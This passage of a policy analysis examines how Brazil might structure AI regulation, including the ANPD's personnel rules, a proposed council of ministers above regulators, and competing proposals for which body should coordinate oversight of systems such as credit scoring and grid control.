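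One risk is that a new head might come from a security company whose clients report their leaks to the ANPD, and might expect to return to that company in a few years. The low salary makes a short stay more likely. The rules do not require a competitive selection, so the agency could directly appoint anyone who met the legal standards for qualifications, experience and integrity.

The change also has good reasons behind it. Someone who has handled leaks inside a company may spot a misleading report sooner than a career official would, and the unit's head would not act alone because the unit answers to the agency's inspection superintendent. The ordinance does not replace the current head, a career civil servant. It creates an opportunity for conflicts of interest, but so far nobody has shown that one exists. The agency could reduce the risk by holding an open selection and barring the new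 head from cases involving former employers or clients.

The ANPD also hires outside consultants. Queiroz (2026), in *ANPD paga R$ 82,8 mil por consultoria*, identifies five contracts of about R$83,000 each for studies on topics including AI, digital advertising and online platforms. The agency pays for them through a project with the United Nations Development Programme. Consultants do not decide cases, but their studies may shape later rules, so the public should know who else they work for.

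On the whole, the fine against ByteDance and the complaints from company lawyers do not suggest a captured agency. The weakness is in its personnel rules, which could allow conflicts of interest that would be hard to detect from outside.

### Ministers above the regulator

Under the executive's SIA bill, ministers could hold five of the six seats on the CBIA, the council at the top of the system, and the ANPD's head would hold the sixth. The president can dismiss ministers at any time. The bill leaves the choice of ministries to a later regulation and does not specify how the council would vote.

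The argument against this design is that the government could use the CBIA to steer the ANPD, which other laws protect from government orders. Under article 2, the council would approve strategic guidelines for AI regulation, and the ANPD and sector regulators would implement them. Most of the council's members would owe their jobs to the president.

A defender can reply that elected governments should choose broad priorities, such as how to balance innovation against safety, while an independent regulator applies the law to particular companies. Brazil's energy sector already has a similar division, in which a council of ministers proposes national policy and agencies regulate the companies.

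The bill's wording, which Marques Junior reproduces, supports this reply for individual cases. No article lets the CBIA open, decide or review a case, and articles 6 and 8 leave inspections and penalties to the regulators. The council could demand that a regulator consider adding a use of AI to the high-risk list, but the regulator would make the decision after an impact analysis and public participation.

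The critics have the better argument about rules. Under Article 8, regulators need only take the CBIA's general guidance into account, which leaves them some room to depart from it. Article 9 is stricter and requires them to observe the council's guidelines when they decide who may follow lighter obligations or none.

Ministers could affect the outcome of a case through the guidelines, without intervening in the case itself. Suppose the guidelines favoured exempting small Brazilian developers from impact assessments, and one of those developers sold a hiring tool that rejected older applicants. The ANPD could still investigate the company, but it might find that the company had never had to assess the tool.

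Article 2's clause on general AI policy bars the CBIA's policies from reducing other bodies' powers, but its clause on regulatory guidelines has no such limit. Congress could add one and change article 9 so that regulators need only take the guidelines into account.

The EDPB asked how much influence an advisory council has over the ANPD, and the CBIA would have more than an advisory role. However, its guidelines would concern AI, and article 5 preserves the agency's existing powers under the LGPD and the Digital ECA. If a company trained a model on personal data unlawfully, the ANPD could still act under the LGPD, whatever the council preferred. It could not rely on the LGPD for AI systems that use no personal data. Bill 2338 contains no council of ministers, so the Chamber's choice between the two texts will also determine how much influence ministers have over AI rules.

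## Is a data protection agency the right body to coordinate AI regulation?

The ANPD specialises in personal data, and how much this matters depends on what the coordinator has to do. Auditing the software used in hospitals or power stations takes more knowledge of those sectors than setting common procedures for impact assessments. The Senate's bill gives the ANPD both tasks.

### The ANPD's case for itself

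In its May 2024 paper, the ANPD described itself as a body created to protect a right that applies in both public and private life. The LGPD covers banks, hospitals, shops and ministries, whereas the Central Bank has no authority over hospitals. A coordinator whose rules must work in all these settings would benefit from experience with all of them.

The ANPD deals with every industry, but only on data protection. Knowing how a hospital should store patient records does little to help a regulator judge whether the hospital's diagnostic software misses tumours. Cade, the competition authority, also deals with every industry, and that alone would not qualify it to coordinate AI rules.

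The agency also argued that its regulatory experience would carry over to AI, and it proposed modelling parts of the AI law on the LGPD. Penalties would follow the LGPD's, including daily fines, and the coordinator could handle similar complaints in batches. The ANPD said this established model would give companies more legal certainty, although it had decided fewer than ten cases under it at the time. Its procedures may also transfer more easily than its technical judgement, because an AI case can depend on how often a system fails and for whom, which the ANPD has rarely had to measure.

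### How much AI uses personal data

In its paper, the ANPD also relies on what it calls an intrinsic connection between AI and data protection. Dora Kaufman, who researches the social effects of AI, disputed this before the Chamber's special committee on 16 September 2025. She argued that the ANPD's expertise is in personal data, but that most AI applications involve none.

Neither side gave figures. *Informação Técnica* (Carneiro and Fernandes, 2025), a summary of the hearing for the committee, records that Renan Gaya, a federal digital-government official, counted 117 AI systems in use across 42 public bodies. The total alone does not settle the question, but sorting the systems by whether they process personal data would settle it for part of the government.

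Twelve of the 14 categories of high-risk use in the Senate's April 2024 draft, a list the ANPD reproduced, would normally involve information about identifiable people, such as job applicants, pupils, patients, borrowers and migrants. The exceptions are safety devices in critical infrastructure and autonomous vehicles, though autonomous vehicles also film pedestrians. The list is only a rough guide to how much high-risk AI involves personal data, because it is older than the text the Senate passed and doesn't show how many systems fall into each category.

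Kaufman and the ANPD could therefore both be right. Most AI in use may forecast demand or tune machinery, while most high-risk AI may make judgements about people. The ANPD's argument depends only on the claim about high-risk AI, because the law would place the heaviest duties on those systems.

Even when an AI system uses personal data, the data may not be what makes it dangerous. A hospital can handle patient data lawfully and still use software that gives wrong diagnoses. One of the draft's criteria for high risk was how easily a system's users could identify the people it affected. The ANPD asked the Senate to drop it, arguing that this did not in itself show a high impact on fundamental rights. That view is sensible, but it weakens the case for giving the coordinating role to a specialist in identifiable data.

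### Data Privacy Brasil wants a stronger coordinator

In its *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), Data Privacy Brasil would keep the ANPD as coordinator and residual regulator but wants it to have much more power. The group argues that the Senate's text gives the coordinator and the sector regulators conflicting powers, and that Brazil could end up with too many rules that contradict each other. In a legal opinion the group commissioned, Palma also supports a central coordinator but recommends tighter limits on it.

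| Matter | Senate text | Data Privacy Brasil | Palma |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANPD's general rules | General rules on AI, with no definition of "general" | A longer and open-ended list of subjects | Four kinds of subject only |
| Specific rules | Sector regulators, following the general rules | Sector regulators, but only once the ANPD has set parameters | Sector regulators, which could challenge the ANPD's rules |
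| High-risk lists | Sector regulators | Sector regulators, subject to review by the ANPD | Sector regulators, with a right for companies to appeal |
| Inspections | Shared | The ANPD has priority and may invite sector regulators | No major change |
| Disputes between regulators | Agreements between them | The ANPD has the final word within the administration | Mediation through the Attorney General's Office |

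The requirement in Data Privacy Brasil's proposal that sector regulators wait for the ANPD's parameters could have the largest effect. It would prevent contradictory rules, but a delay at the ANPD, like the one in its project on AI and the LGPD, could keep regulators such as the Central Bank and Anvisa from issuing AI rules they had ready.

The ANPD's final authority over interpretation would include deciding the extent of its own powers. The agency asked for this in 2024, and Data Privacy Brasil repeats the agency's wording. A sector regulator that thought the ANPD had exceeded its powers would have to accept the ANPD's answer or seek a remedy outside the administration.

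Data Privacy Brasil supports the ANPD as coordinator, but says that the agency's action and the existing legal tools have not been enough to protect people's right to object when companies such as Meta and LinkedIn use their data to train AI by default. It wants the AI law to state that right explicitly. A critic could see the same failure as a reason to choose another coordinator, although the group also blames the legal tools.

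### Palma would limit it

Palma rejects a "super agency" for AI. She argues that no single body could have the technical knowledge or the budget to regulate every use, and that concentrating so much power would create a considerable risk of capture.

Palma's main concern about the coordinator's discretion is the clause in article 46 that lets the ANPD issue general rules on AI. She considers this power unlimited because the bill never defines "general". She would limit it to matters that a law assigns to the ANPD, the uniform exercise of people's rights, safeguards, and the running of the SIA.

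Palma's explanation limits safeguards to systemic risk and emergencies, but her proposed wording for the article mentions only "safeguard measures". An ambitious coordinator could interpret that phrase broadly, so the Chamber would do better to include the limit in the article itself.

Palma leaves the ANPD fairly free within those limits. The bill often requires the agency to act "in collaboration" with other members of the SIA but does not specify what happens if they disagree. Palma would define collaboration as non-binding, so that a sector regulator could object to a general rule but not veto it. She also suggests that the coordinator's guidelines should be recommendations, whereas Data Privacy Brasil wants them to bind sector regulators.

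Palma proposes that SIA members comment on each other's draft rules twice, when work begins and again after public consultation, to catch overlaps early. She would also let two regulators with a shared interest write a single rule together. This would be simpler than the "coordinated decision" that federal law has allowed since 2021, which requires at least three bodies. She knows of no case in which that procedure has been used.

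If a conflict remained, a sector regulator could suspend an ANPD rule by challenging it, for example for being too specific or creating excessive bureaucracy. The ANPD could do the same to a sector rule that contradicted its general rules. The body that wrote the rule would consider the challenge first, and a chamber of the Attorney General's Office could then take up the dispute. This would protect sector regulators from overreach, but almost any of them could complain of excessive bureaucracy, and a few challenges might stall the ANPD's rules for months.

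Palma credits this mechanism to a public law group at the Getulio Vargas Foundation (FGV), an academic institution. The group's April 2024 draft also named the ANPD as the system's central body, so the agency had academic support for the role before it argued for it in May.

Palma doubts whether the ANPD has the capacity for its residual role. Article 47 could cover every economic activity without a regulator, including some that do not exist yet, and she warns that these activities might be regulated only on paper. She suggests, among other remedies, treating approved self-regulatory bodies as regulators of their own fields, which would leave fewer activities to the ANPD. The ANPD opposed a similar clause in 2024, arguing that self-regulation should complement state regulation and never block it.

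### What speakers told the Chamber

The Chamber's special committee held 12 hearings between May and September 2025. Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025) calculate in *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* that about 33% of the outside speakers came from the private sector, 28% from government, 22% from civil society and 15% from the technical and scientific community. All three work for Data Privacy Brasil, which is a party to the debate, but they state that their analysis does not express its position.

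Rodrigues and colleagues found that speakers disagreed over whether Brazil needs a new AI regulator. Some feared that relying on existing bodies would overload them and create overlapping powers. Others thought that building on bodies such as the ANPD and Anatel would be cheaper and legally safer. The speakers were anonymised, so the account does not show whether companies and civil society took opposite sides.

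The two industry speakers named in the summary of the September hearing objected to the bill rather than to the ANPD. Jonathan Goudinho of IBM Brasil said that criteria for high risk such as "harmful potential" were too vague. According to Carneiro and Fernandes, he also worried that the developer of a general-purpose model might be held responsible for risks that only its business customers control. A different coordinator would not solve either problem, although vague criteria give more power to whoever interprets them.

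Marcos Ferrari of Conexis, which represents telecommunications companies, wanted the law to exclude the sector. He argued that AI used to manage networks does not affect fundamental rights, and he praised Anatel's efforts to simplify regulation. If the Chamber agreed, the AI law's coordinator would not oversee telecommunications companies, whichever body held that role.

Two speakers cannot represent all of industry. Zanatta and Rielli describe business opposition to the coordinator's power, but a company could oppose that power without thinking that data protection was the wrong expertise for the role.

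Government speakers had different proposals for the SIA. Gaya favoured sector agencies alongside a central regulator because the sectors differ so much. The head of Serpro, the federal data-processing company, suggested that Serpro should take part in the SIA. Carneiro and Fernandes note that Serpro has built more than 250 AI solutions, so it would help oversee the kind of system it makes.

### Other possible coordinators

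Kaufman proposed that the members of the SIA elect a coordinator from among themselves every two years. The coordinator would harmonise rules and share good practice. Sector agencies would have the final say in their own fields, and ministries would create departments to regulate everything else. Her objection applies to any central agency, not only the ANPD. According to Carneiro and Fernandes, she argued that none would have the knowledge and capacity to regulate such a variety of sectors.

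Rotating the coordinating role would stop one agency from shaping the whole system around its own field. But a two-year term is shorter than the time the ANPD has spent on its unfinished AI project, and each new coordinator would have to learn the job. Short terms would matter less if the coordinator wrote no binding rules, but then it could not settle a disagreement between the Central Bank and Anvisa over what companies must explain to the people their systems affect.

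Ministries are also poorly suited to covering the gaps between sectors. Kaufman made training a precondition, so she did not assume they were ready. Even with trained staff, ministries would answer to ministers, so the government would directly regulate AI in much of the private economy.

A new AI agency could hire engineers from the start and would have no reason to treat AI mainly as a data problem. But it would probably take years to build, as the ANPD's long wait for permanent staff suggests. Palma points out that creating a regulator takes laws, budgets and recruitment exams, while existing agencies have working procedures.

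Virgílio Almeida, an emeritus professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, called for a national reference centre on AI to work out protocols and limits, according to Carneiro and Fernandes. Such a centre could be combined with any of these designs. It could give the ANPD technical advice that its own staff cannot yet provide, though it would need money and specialists too.

Leaving AI to the sector regulators alone would put decisions with the people who know each industry best, but a clothing chain's hiring tool, for example, would have no AI regulator. Palma adds that this approach would create a perverse incentive to abolish regulators or strip them of powers so that companies could use AI without rules.

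Anatel would be a stronger candidate than the ANPD on capacity. Its discretionary budget is many times larger, and Palma uses it as her example of a regulator fully able to handle AI. But its expertise is no better suited to the role. Telecoms networks are at least as far from hiring or medicine as personal data is, so Kaufman's objection to the ANPD would apply to Anatel too.

### Three systems under the Senate's text

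For a bank's credit-scoring model, the Central Bank would write the specific rules, decide whether the model belonged on its high-risk list, receive the bank's impact assessment and ordinarily punish violations. The ANPD would set the general requirements for the assessment and the deadlines for explaining decisions to customers. It could also audit the model, and it would still enforce the LGPD against the bank.

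Kaufman's objection is weak here because the model uses personal data. The difficulty is that article 25, which Palma reproduces, requires both the ANPD and the sector regulator to set how often companies must update their assessments. If the ANPD required updates every year and the Central Bank every two years, article 25 would not settle which interval the bank must follow. Article 48 would favour the ANPD if the interval counted as a "general rule", but the bill does not define "general rule". Data Privacy Brasil's proposal would avoid the conflict by removing sector regulators' power to set rules on assessment procedure.

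If a power grid control system balanced supply and demand using only equipment readings, the electricity regulator, Aneel, would write the technical rules and decide whether the system was high-risk. If a fault cut off the supply, the operator would report it to Aneel. The ANPD would set the general procedure for reporting serious incidents and could audit the system if it was high-risk.

The objection about personal data is strongest here. An agency used to data leaks might design a report that records how many people a fault affected but omits the readings engineers need to find the cause. Aneel could point this out during drafting, and article 49 lets the ANPD accredit outside institutions to help with audits. These safeguards reduce the danger, but they would leave the ANPD dependent on others for nearly all the relevant expertise. The executive's SIA bill would avoid part of the problem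 by leaving such audits to Aneel.

Suppose a company offers a general-purpose language model that other businesses can build into their products. The ANPD would approve codes of conduct for such models and, as residual regulator, would write the rules for the developer, inspect it and punish it. The ANPD's limited capacity would matter most here because it would have no sector regulator to share the work with.

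The ANPD's expertise in data protection would be of some use in regulating AI. Developers often train AI models on personal data, and the ANPD has already dealt with this practice in its case against Meta. It has much less experience with other dangers, such as systemic harm to cybersecurity and elections. The ANPD included these harms in the criteria for high risk it proposed in 2024, and a model could cause them without misusing anyone's data.

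The division of responsibility between the ANPD and other regulators would also depend on how a model is used. In Goudinho's example, a shop and a medical service could both use the same model. The ANPD would probably oversee the shop's chatbot, while a health regulator would oversee the medical service's diagnostic tool. If the tool gave a wrong diagnosis, the two regulators would have to work out whether the fault lay in the model or in how the medical service had used it. Kaufman's plan would assign unregulated sectors to ministries, but a model used by shops, clinics and banks does not fall within any one ministry's field.
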